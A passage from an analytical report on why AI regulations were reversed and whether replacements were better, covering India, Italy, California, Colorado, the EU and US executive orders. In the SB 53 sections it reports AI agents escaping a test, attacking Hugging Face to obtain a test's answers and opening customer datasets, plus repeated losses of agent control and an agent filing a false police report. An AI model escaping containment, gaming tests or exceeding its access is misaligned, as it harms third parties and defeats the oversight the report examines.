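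The plan then lost momentum. Zuckerberg raised concerns about it with Trump by phone in mid-August, according to a Politico report described in Constantin (2026), *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. By early September, a weaker option was also under discussion, a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body before the effort stalled. Congress had its own proposals, such as the draft Great American AI Act.

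Constantin sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the White House. The order of 2 June fits this poorly, because the draft that Trump refused to sign in May was already voluntary. Industry contact delayed that order by twelve days and shortened the review. Complaints from the same executives had also helped to raise the idea of a regulator, and they contained real information about planning a product launch without knowing the rules. A standing body with published criteria would address that problem, but until someone creates one, nobody can check the lesson or its results.

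On 9 October the administration moved towards a duty for every developer when its new AI task force said that companies must report security incidents involving their models. The task force, led by Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was also shaping the government's wider dealings with developers. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a further proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. Regular reports from all developers would let officials compare a new jailbreak with earlier ones, which they had no routine way of doing on 12 June.

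## What caused the reversals?

Companies opposed nearly every AI rule that a government later reversed, but they also opposed rules that survived, so opposition alone explains little. Two American rules ended because the government changed, and unfinished standards help explain why the EU postponed one part of its AI Act but not another. Most of the other reversals had several causes.

### Seven conditions in nine episodes

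The table marks whether each of seven conditions was present before the reversal, not whether it caused the reversal. "Documented" means an official text, a date or the decision maker's own words establish that the condition was present. "Alleged" means critics, lawyers or commentators assert or infer it. "Absent" means the evidence suggests the condition was not present, and "unclear" means there is too little evidence to decide. Rivalry includes competition for investment or technological leadership, as well as conflict between a state and the federal government. A change of government counts only if the government that issued the rule changed.

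| Episode | Little consultation | Undefined terms | Weak legal authority | Industry opposition | Rivalry between jurisdictions | Change of government | Standards or guidance not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's permit requirement | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Absent | Documented |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Documented | Unclear | Absent | Documented | Unclear | Absent | Unclear |
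| California's SB 1047 | Absent | Unclear | Unclear | Documented | Alleged | Absent | Documented |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented |
| EU high-risk rules | Absent | Documented | Absent | Documented | Alleged | Unclear | Documented |
| Biden's AI order | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Documented | Documented | Unclear |
| Diffusion rule | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Documented | Documented | Documented | Unclear |
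| Draft order of 21 May 2026 | Unclear | Documented | Absent | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented |
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | Documented | Unclear | Alleged | Documented | Unclear | Absent | Documented |

Industry opposition appears in eight of the nine rows, so it cannot explain why India's permit requirement lasted two weeks and Colorado's duty of care lasted two years.

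The measures in India, Italy and the Fable case were all reversed within a month. They could be reversed this quickly because the office that imposed each one could also lift it. Officials had acted with little or no consultation, which may explain why the measures contained mistakes.

Some of the conditions also reinforce each other. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that India's advisory used terms such as "untested" and "significant" without uniform definitions. This gave companies more to object to, and the ministry's weak legal position may have made their objections more effective. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, describes a study of 40 American rules in which agencies gave way less to interest groups when Congress had clearly authorised the rule. India's ministry had no such authorisation. But it withdrew the permit requirement without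 giving a reason, according to AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY advisory on AI sparks industry debate over regulation clarity*, so outsiders cannot confirm this explanation.

Weak legal authority caused one reversal that is not in the table, the annulment of Italy's fine against OpenAI. The evidence for this cause is unusually good because the judge had to give reasons and gave only this one.

### How to separate causes that occur together

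The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the group that redesigned Colorado's act to concerns about overregulation, and cites the EU's agreement to delay its own AI act as one sign of them. Such concerns may well have prompted the group, but the EU's agreement did not, because it was reached in May 2026, two months after the group had published its proposal.

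Checking dates is a simple form of process tracing, a method for explaining a single case from evidence about how it unfolded. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests that such evidence can provide. Suppose the explanation to be tested is that lobbyists persuaded an official to drop a rule:

- A straw-in-the-wind test makes the explanation slightly more or less likely. The official met several lobbyists that month, for example, but officials often do.
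- A hoop test can rule the explanation out but cannot confirm it. The lobbyists must have made contact before the official decided.
- A smoking-gun test can confirm the explanation, though failing it does only modest damage. An email in which the official agrees to drop the rule at a company's request would pass, but many officials would never write one.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Complete files recording every proposal, and the reason for the final choice, might do this.

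In practice, the tests are often weaker than their names suggest. Mahoney, another political scientist, explains that when there is considerable doubt about a hoop or smoking-gun test, it becomes a straw-in-the-wind test, which provides only weak evidence. For example, an unnamed source's account of an email is much less convincing than the email itself.

Collier's 2019 addendum to the article recommends newer methods that treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. Suppose a researcher first considers lobbying and a drafting flaw the only possible explanations for a reversal, and equally likely. She then finds that officials changed only the clause the lobbyists disliked. If she would expect this in 60% of cases decided by lobbying and 20% of those decided by a flaw, the odds become three to one in favor of lobbying, and its probability rises from 50% to 75%. A second piece of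 evidence of the same strength would raise it to 90%, but only if it were independent of the first, so two news articles that rely on the same official should count as one piece of evidence.

The addendum also warns that rival explanations need not exclude each other. A lobbyist may succeed by pointing out a real flaw.

### Lobbying or a drafting flaw?

Trump refused to sign an AI order on 21 May 2026, then signed a version of it twelve days later. The case is useful because outsiders can compare the two texts. Trump may have refused because David Sacks and other critics talked him out of signing, or because the draft had flaws that officials needed time to fix.

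The draft did have problems. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked why the Treasury would lead work on finding and fixing security vulnerabilities, which two other agencies usually handle. The draft also left unclear which models the review would cover and whether a company could show a model to allied governments for their own safety tests during the 90 days.

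| Evidence | If lobbying decided it | If a drafting flaw decided it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | A critic reaches Trump before he cancels | Officials identify the flaw before he cancels | Sacks called that morning, before the cancellation |
| Changes to the text | They match the critics' complaint | They repair the unclear parts | The review fell from 90 days to 30, and little else changed |
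| Internal documents | A note links the new period to a critic's request | A memo from before the call proposes the new period on practical grounds | No such document is public |

Sacks's lobbying passes the hoop test on timing. The evidence that Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg caused the cancellation is weaker. Axios reported that both men also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But according to Demystify's *Trump kills AI safety order*, Musk denied any part in the decision and said he still did not know what was in the order, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the cancellation. Axios and Meta could both be right about Zuckerberg, because the White House cancelled about three hours before an afternoon ceremony, and he could have spoken to Trump later that morning. If Meta is right, his call cannot have caused the cancellation.

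The drafting explanation is harder to reconcile with the text. Apart from the shorter review, BGR found only one notable difference between the draft and the signed order, the Commerce Secretary's place in the chain of consultation. The Treasury's role therefore seems to have survived, and a classified test still decided which models were covered. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, likewise found the two versions almost identical apart from the review period. If officials had stopped the order to fix its drafting, they would probably have changed more. The thirty-day review would also shorten any delay to allied testing without removing it.

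The change does match what Sacks had complained about. On the day of the signing he called it a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). His praise is evidence that he wanted the change, but it does not prove that he caused it, because a lobbyist has reason to celebrate a change whoever caused it. An admission from Trump would be stronger evidence, and Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists such "confessions" among the typical kinds of evidence in process tracing. Trump's stated worry about China was close to Sacks's argument, but Trump did not credit Sacks with it.

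A third explanation is that Trump hates regulation, which one of Axios's sources gave as the main reason. That alone doesn't easily explain why he agreed to a ceremony or signed almost the same text twelve days later, but it may explain why a single telephone call was enough to make him cancel. Lobbying by Sacks is the most likely reason for the cancellation and probably for the 30-day review period, although the evidence for his call comes largely from unnamed officials. The conclusion about the review period would change if a White House memo from before 21 May was found to recommend 30 days because government testers could not handle longer reviews.

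### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the usual explanation, a rule that threatens the profits of a few companies gives each of them a strong reason to fight it. Murphy (2012) describes such companies investing in lawyers, consultants, scientists and lobbyists. Millions of people may benefit from the same rule, but each gains too little to put similar effort into defending it.

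This logic fits the eight rows with industry opposition, but it fits the details less well because AI companies often disagreed. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary vetting in the May draft, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The critics had better access. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that their push succeeded because they could appeal to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Two of the industry's largest developers lost the argument that week, so it would be misleading to call this capture by "the industry". Three weeks later, the same administration took Anthropic's best models offline. A captured regulator would be unlikely to do that to a leading company unless the company's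 rivals had captured it, and there is no good evidence that they had.

Research on why governments end programmes offers another explanation. *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination* (DeLeon, 1983) identified three reasons for ending a policy: saving money, inefficiency and political ideology. Ideology appeared to matter most, though formal evaluation was becoming more important. *How do populist discourses influence policy termination?* (Policy & Politics, 2025) describes later work by Bhatia on how populist leaders use vague, emotive ideas to build support for dismantling policies. The complaint to Axios that the May draft was "just something doomers wanted" is somewhat similar, since it dismisses the order by labelling its supporters.

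Ideology best explains the end of Biden's AI order. Trump's party had already promised to repeal the order before his officials reviewed it. DeLeon's other two reasons are hard to apply to the AI cases because they depend on evidence of what a policy costs or achieves, and most of these rules ended before producing any.

The work done under a policy can continue after the policy ends. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The Trump administration similarly kept Biden's AI Safety Institute, renaming it and later relying on it to test models.

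### Would more consultation have prevented the mistakes?

Studies of American rulemaking suggest that consultation changes rules, though not equally for everyone. Agencies generally have to publish a draft, accept written comments and respond to the important ones. Yackee's review describes an analysis of almost 1,500 comments on the 40 rules mentioned above, which found that the final rules tended to move in the direction the comments favoured and often adopted specific recommendations. Other researchers cited in the review found few major changes at the comment stage, and thought that earlier lobbying, before the draft is published, matters more.

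Businesses seem to benefit most from commenting on proposed rules. In 2006, Yackee and a co-author studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Their influence grew with their share of the comments. *Comments that Count* (2026) found a similar pattern in the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules on corporate governance. The commission was more likely to cite letters from public companies and to make material changes in line with them, particularly when the letters favoured management.

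Yackee cautions that this is not necessarily capture, because companies often know more about how a rule would work, and agencies pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones. That would apply strongly to AI, where the developer may be the only one who can say whether a test is feasible.

The design of a consultation also affects what a regulator hears. According to the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, Rachel Augustine Potter found that agencies under pressure from interest groups propose complicated rules and allow less time for comment. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond more to coalitions whose members represent different kinds of people. An AI regulator could therefore hold a consultation and still hear little beyond what it had planned to hear.

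If these American results carry over to India, a consultation there would probably have removed the permit requirement before it was issued, largely because companies objected to it. Those objections are also the most likely reason the requirement was dropped two weeks after it was issued. Consultation would have avoided the reversal, but it would not necessarily have given the public a better rule.

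### China corrected its rules before they applied

China's rules on generative AI provide a comparison because they also began with a check before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final text, the Interim Measures, is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. The table draws on Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and the Library of Congress's *China* (2023).

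| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment before launch | All public services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Providers must ensure it is authentic and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve it |
| Users' real identities | Providers must ask for them | Dropped |
| Unlawful output | Prevent its recurrence within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
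| Fines in the measures themselves | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | Dropped |
| Research and internal use | Coverage unclear | Excluded if the public gets no service |
| Services from abroad | No specific provision | Regulator can have them blocked |

The change to the training data requirement addressed a technical difficulty, since a developer that trains on huge amounts of text from the internet cannot guarantee that all of it is true but can filter it and record what it did. Regulators also kept substantial control over the market under the final text. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly filed their algorithms and received approval to offer services to the public.

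Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) attribute the revision to public feedback. Sun and Zeng, more cautiously, name Baidu, SenseTime and several other companies, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry, among those whose comments appear to have had an effect. But the internet regulator had published the draft alone, and six other bodies, including the ministries for science and industry, joined it in issuing the final text. Bargaining among these agencies could have produced some of the same concessions. Without the comments or the agencies' internal drafts, it is hard to tell how much feedback and bargaining each contributed.

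Like companies in India, companies in China therefore won concessions, but they did so before they had to comply with anything. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes the three months from draft to final text as unusually quick. That speed weakens the excuse that a new technology leaves no time to consult.

### A contested rule that kept its date

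The EU's AI Act allows a comparison within a single law. The European executives who asked for a pause in July 2025 wanted it for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models still began to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned.

Both sets of duties were in the same law and had the same opponents, so the difference in available guidance is a better explanation for why only the high-risk duties were delayed. In July the Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models could follow, but the committees writing the high-risk standards had already missed their deadline. Other differences may also have helped keep the model rules on schedule. These rules directly affected far fewer companies, and the Commission's own AI Office was to supervise them, so they did not depend on every member state appointing an authority. The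 request for a pause also came only weeks before the model rules took effect, so granting it would have required very fast legislation.

The voluntary review in Trump's June order is a weaker example of survival, since it was first delayed and shortened. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump signed after senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had also pressed for mandatory testing days before the cancelled ceremony. Together, leading developers, Treasury officials and populists critical of Silicon Valley resembled the mixed coalitions that Dwidar found effective, though nobody has shown that their support changed Trump's mind.

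### How far nine cases can support a causal claim

Studying only reversed rules can make a common condition look like a cause. If industry opposed 90 of 100 AI rules, and governments reversed nine of those 90 and one of the other ten, industry would have opposed 90% of the reversed rules. But the chance of reversal would be 10% with or without opposition. Comparing the reversed rules with China's measures and the EU's model rules reduces this problem a little, but two cases chosen because they are well known are not enough to estimate how often opposed and unopposed rules are reversed.

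The table is also too small for statistics. It has only nine rows, while seven conditions that can each be present or absent form 128 combinations. The rows are not independent, because four of the reversals took place under Trump and involved some of the same advisers. Most of the unclear cells are in the rows for Biden's two rules and the Italian block, so a condition that looks rare may just be poorly recorded.

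A few well-documented cases can support claims about what is possible, which Blatter calls "possibilistic generalization". A new president can end an AI rule before anyone reviews it, and a court can annul a fine because the wrong country's regulator imposed it. Neither case shows how likely the next rule is to be reversed in the same way. To estimate that, researchers would need to list every AI rule that a group of governments proposed over several years, including the obscure ones that nobody fought over, and record the seven conditions for each before checking whether it survived.

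## Were the later rules better than the ones they replaced?

The later rules were mostly cheaper for companies, and none seems to rest on weaker legal ground than the rule it replaced. But protection clearly improved in only one of the eight pairs compared below, and in three the regulator will learn less, at least for now, than it would have under the old rule. SB 53 is the most useful case because it has been in force since January 2026. Its main weakness became clear in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked another company, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

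### Five measures and no total

A rule can be better or worse than its predecessor in at least five ways:

- Clarity: can a company tell from the text whether the rule covers it and what it has to do?
- Legal soundness: did the issuer have the power to make the rule, and would a court uphold it?
- Protection: how much harm would the rule prevent if everyone obeyed it?
- Cost of compliance: how much time and money must companies spend? A lower cost counts as better.
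- Information: what will the regulator know after a year that it did not know before?

A narrower rule is often better by some of these measures and worse by others, because a single clause can affect several of them. Suppose a law requires 200 employers to test their hiring software every year at $10,000 a test, and ten of the tests uncover discrimination. Repealing the requirement saves employers $2 million a year, but it leaves ten employers using biased software, and the regulator no longer finds out which products fail. The shorter law may also be clearer, because it has fewer terms to define, and easier to defend in court, because it has fewer clauses to challenge.

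The scores below have no total because adding them up would require deciding how much money must be saved to justify a given loss of protection. The two sides disagree about exactly that.

The comparison treats each pair of rules as if both had applied in full. This matters most for California, where SB 1047 was vetoed. SB 53 protects people less than SB 1047 would have as written, but people have more protection than they did after the veto, when California had neither law.

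### Eight pairs of rules

"Unclear" means that evidence is missing. The diffusion rule does not appear because the Commerce Department rescinded it without replacing it.

| Old and new rule | Clarity | Legal soundness | Protection | Cost of compliance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: permit advisory, then the text of 15 March 2024 | Better: no permit without a procedure, though "unreliable" has no definition | Better: the ministry dropped the clause with the weakest basis | Unclear: with no test to pass, permits might have stopped nothing harmful | Better: no permits or status reports | Worse: the ministry cancelled the status reports |
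| India: labels under the advisories, then the rules of February 2026 | Better: the rules say which media they cover and list exemptions | Better: the ministry used its rule-making power | Better: the duties now bind, though text falls outside them | Worse: companies must block unlawful media and obey some takedown orders within three hours | Unclear: no figures on compliance |
| Italy: block on ChatGPT, then nine conditions | Better: nine tasks, each with a date | Same: the court annulled only the later fine | Mixed: lasting notices and opt-outs replaced a complete but temporary halt | Better: the service could return | Better: OpenAI told the regulator how it had handled each condition |
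| California: SB 1047, then SB 53 | Mixed: revenue is easy to check, but companies' own frameworks can be vague | Unclear: no court has tested either | Worse: no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Better: no compulsory audits, and fewer companies with full duties | Mixed: more public reports, but fewer incidents to report |
| Colorado: 2024 act, then 2026 act | Unclear: key terms depend on rules that were still in draft in October | Better: legislators removed the duty that xAI attacked, though no court has ruled | Worse: no special duty to look for discrimination in advance | Better: no impact assessments, but nobody knows the saving | Worse: no assessments and no reports of discrimination |
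| EU: high-risk rules on the original dates, then on the later ones | Mixed: firm dates, but standards still unfinished | Same: Parliament and Council adopted both | Worse for now: a delay of 12 to 16 months, despite new bans on sexual deepfakes | Better: more time, though most duties remain | Worse for now: companies have less to report |
| Washington: Biden's reporting duty, then the order of June 2026 | Worse: a classified test replaced a public threshold | Better: a voluntary review needs less legal power | Unclear: officials can test models early, but developers can refuse | Unclear: no comparable figures | Unclear: it depends on how many developers take part |
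| Washington: controls on Fable and Mythos, then Anthropic's promises | Mixed: Anthropic knows what it promised, but Commerce set no criteria for new controls | Better: an agreement avoids the disputed reading of export law | Unclear: a new filter blocks one technique, but other models could produce the same attack | Better: both models came back | Better: early access for testers and notice of serious jailbreaks |

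These are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several of them. The cost column is the most lopsided, with six improvements out of eight, because companies had complained about nearly all the old rules and governments were partly responding to those complaints. The information column deserves more attention than it usually gets. A government that gives up some protection because it is unsure of the danger has a strong reason to collect more information in return, but only Italy and the Commerce Department clearly did so.

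### SB 53's first eleven months

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but there seems to be no official count of the frameworks published or the incidents reported. Legislators exempted incident reports from public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained shortly before the law took effect. The Office of Emergency Services shares the reports with legislators and the governor, sometimes after removing what companies call trade secrets, and will produce its first report on them in 2027.

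An early accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had ignored its own framework in releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project thought OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report.

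The dispute shows that a small outside group could compare a company's conduct with its promises, and SB 53 had made breaking those promises punishable. But the law has each company write the text that the attorney general must enforce, so vague drafting helps the company. There is no sign that the attorney general penalised OpenAI over the model.

The July attack was much more serious. About 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It also found that they had opened five customer datasets. OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

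Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The definitions Goodwin (2025) quotes help explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently injured nobody. The law's exception for deceptive models applies only when they have raised the risk of a catastrophe.

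Scott Wiener thinks California should have kept his original draft, SB 1047. It might well have worked better here, since at least its test for reporting a stolen model did not require an injury. But the bill's critical harms were very large, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that five datasets were far too small to qualify. A reporting deadline also wouldn't have helped during the days when OpenAI itself didn't know what had happened.

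### How the state found out about the other incidents

California got its information by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents.

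He brought the state's biggest case against a frontier developer under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The case does not depend on SB 53, the law the state wrote for such developers. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support his argument. But he seeks the civil penalties of $2,500 per violation that the older law allows, not the $1 million that SB 53 allows. This is slightly odd, because he alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles the conduct that SB 53 punishes. Perhaps those policies were not in the published framework.

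OpenAI says it is working on the problem and argues that Bonta is targeting something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be true. Four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of attacks and similar losses of control. In one incident, an agent allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Courts have not tested these claims. If the problem is as common as OpenAI suggests, that is a good reason to make every developer report it, which a lawsuit against one company cannot do.

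OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*), but in August 2026 it asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By mid-September, Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits, a subject that legislators had cut from SB 53 a year earlier. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026) lists them among many AI bills from that session. Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

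Legislators are therefore revising the approach quickly, as SB 53's opening findings had said they might need to. But much of the evidence that prompted the new debate came from Hugging Face, journalists and a subpoena, and little of it seems to have come through SB 53's reporting system.

### Is disclosure too weak, or narrow enough to work?

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 on ten principles and finds that it fully meets none of them. It rates three as "partial" (security, transparency and cooperation), five as "vague" (including safety, accountability and governance) and two as "absent". The low ratings are mostly because SB 53 lacks things that SB 1047 contained, such as a ban on dangerous releases, compulsory audits and a dedicated regulator. The analysis summarizes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure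 of intentions".

The ten ratings make SB 53 look worse than it is, and the marks for safety and accountability matter more than the two "absent" marks. One "absent" mark is for data stewardship, which includes intellectual property and the origin of training data, but SB 53 is a law about catastrophes, and California has a separate law on disclosing training data. The other is for explainability, meaning methods for finding out why a model gave an answer. Legislators could hardly have required explainability in 2025 without specifying methods that researchers were still developing.

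*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises several of the same omissions. It argues that there were no agreed standards for dangerous AI behaviour, so fixed technical requirements would have written guesses into law. It says disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and gives the state "the data it needs to address risks as they emerge". Tran reports that some opponents of SB 1047 also praised SB 53 as more balanced, including the investor Martin Casado, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and the former White House adviser Dean Ball.

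The foundation itself worries that quarterly summaries of companies' internal risk assessments will become a formality that nobody analyses. It also worries about the threshold of 10^26 computing operations because, it says, the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need only half as many in May 2027 and a quarter in September 2028. An equally capable model would then fall outside the law unless legislators had changed the threshold.

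The two sides disagree about whether a government should require safeguards before it has good evidence on which ones work. They mostly agree that disclosure is useful only if someone checks it. The July attack is a problem for the Reason Foundation's position because the state did not get the data it needed, at least not through SB 53. The attack also supports one complaint in the Stanford analysis, that the law does not require companies to monitor their models in real time. It does not show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. That bill's ban on releases would not have applied to models OpenAI was still testing, although its security and shutdown duties might have applied.

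A more sympathetic group has reached a similar conclusion about reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to ease something like the Collingridge dilemma, because the law makes companies produce evidence that later rules can use. But it also says California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The group includes people who worked on the report behind SB 53, among them Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders. They have good reason to favor the law, so their doubts about its reporting carry more weight than an opponent's would.

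### Colorado's two sides use different measures

Colorado's new act has no results yet because it does not apply until 1 January 2027. So far the two sides have argued mostly about the attorney general's draft rules. EPIC and its allies have asked for stronger rules, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked for more time and a cost estimate.

The consumer groups worry mainly about protection, and they have a point, since the new act's rights mainly help people who notice that something went wrong and have the time to pursue it. The business groups worry about clarity and cost, and they also have a point on both, since a company cannot train staff for "meaningful human review" until it knows what the phrase requires.

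Without a cost estimate, businesses cannot show that the old impact assessments would have been ruinously expensive, nor can consumer groups show that they would have been affordable. The attorney general's yearly enforcement reports won't settle this. Data on how many people asked for a human review and how often the reviewer changed the decision would be more useful. If reviewers almost never changed a decision, the software could have been good or the reviews could have been superficial, and only examining the software would show which.

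### Did Europe fix anything, or only buy time?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has mostly postponed this problem. The Digital Omnibus promised simplification, but she calls its changes "more cosmetic than real." The table gives her argument some support. Apart from the later dates and some relief for smaller companies, nearly all the duties she considers excessive remain.

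Her criticism comes from the side that wants lighter rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that digital-rights groups think the EU's wider deregulation plan, which also covers privacy law, goes too far, while industry calls it too slow. Parliament would not accept that keeping the duties was a failure, since the stated aim in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) was to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

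The reply to Raposo is that companies and regulators needed time more than a different law. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the delay, according to the headline of Clancy (2026), *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Their reaction proves little, since almost anyone welcomes a later deadline. The Commission's use of the extra time is better evidence.

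Under the Act, some organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, and they must use an official template to do so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft of that template in November 2026. Comments were due by 15 January 2027, and organisations could volunteer to test the template. The duty was originally due to begin in August 2026, before even the draft was ready. If the Commission finishes the template promptly, organisations should now have several months with the final version before the duty begins on 2 December 2027.

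The delay did improve clarity, but a good template does not resolve Raposo's objection that the duties themselves are too heavy. Her claim will be easier to judge in 2028. If the standards and guidance are complete by then and competent companies still cannot comply at a reasonable cost, she was right, but if they can, the law's main problem was a lack of preparation.

The EU has one advantage over California in the meantime. Its rules on general-purpose models were not delayed, and the Commission has used the Act to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed as a result. The answers may still be poor. An open letter described by Uuk complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Stanford analysis makes much the same complaint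 about California.

### Did a formal inquiry lead to better rules?

One might expect a rule that follows an inquiry to be better than one that officials redraft in a hurry. Of the later rules, SB 53 and India's labelling rules clearly followed an inquiry or a public consultation. India's replacement advisory, Italy's nine conditions and the terms for Fable's return were each settled within weeks, under pressure to end a problem the government had just created.

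The rules that took longer to write were not clearly better. India's labelling rules improved on three measures, but so did the replacement it wrote in two weeks. SB 53 improved on only one. Italy and the Commerce Department both acted in a hurry and still improved on information, but each was bargaining with one company that badly wanted its product back. A legislature writing a law for a whole industry doesn't have that leverage.

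Colorado and the EU fit neither group. Colorado's working group spent months on its proposal, but legislators passed the new act only weeks before the old one was due to apply. The EU legislated at roughly its normal pace as the August 2026 date approached.

This comparison is very weak. It compares two cases with three, and a different judgment on a single score would change the result. The starting points also differ. A permit with no procedure is easy to improve in two weeks, while SB 1047 was a detailed bill that legislators had already amended for months. Governments also tend to hold inquiries when a question is hard and not urgent, so the rules that follow may look worse simply because the problems were harder.

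Comparing drafts of the same law avoids some of this. SB 53's July 2025 version, written just after the working group's report, included audits and other checks that legislators had removed by September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The July version was therefore stronger on protection and information, but the negotiated version was cheaper and might have been the only one that could pass.

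India's labelling rules allow a similar comparison on a smaller scale. The clauses that the public saw in the October 2025 draft were narrower and more workable in the final version, but the three-hour takedown limit, which was not in the draft, is one of the harshest parts of the rules.

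## When should a regulator act now and revise later, rather than wait?

A regulator should act early when a harm would be large or hard to undo and the rule would be easy to remove. It has more reason to wait when companies could never recover the money they spend on compliance, when the harm builds up slowly, or when the rule would prevent anyone from finding out whether the harm is real. Economists have methods for weighing these considerations when the regulator can estimate the probability of the harm. If it can't, it can still look for a rule that would work tolerably well whether or not the fears prove justified.

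### Harm that lasts and money that is gone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible development. Suppose that building on a wetland would be worth 60 in the future, while preserving it would be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. Preservation is worth 50 on average, so a planner who has to decide today builds. A planner who can wait for scientists to establish the wetland's value will preserve it if it is worth 100 and build if it is worth nothing, for an average value of 80. The extra 20 is option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Building today makes sense only if starting earlier is worth more than 20.

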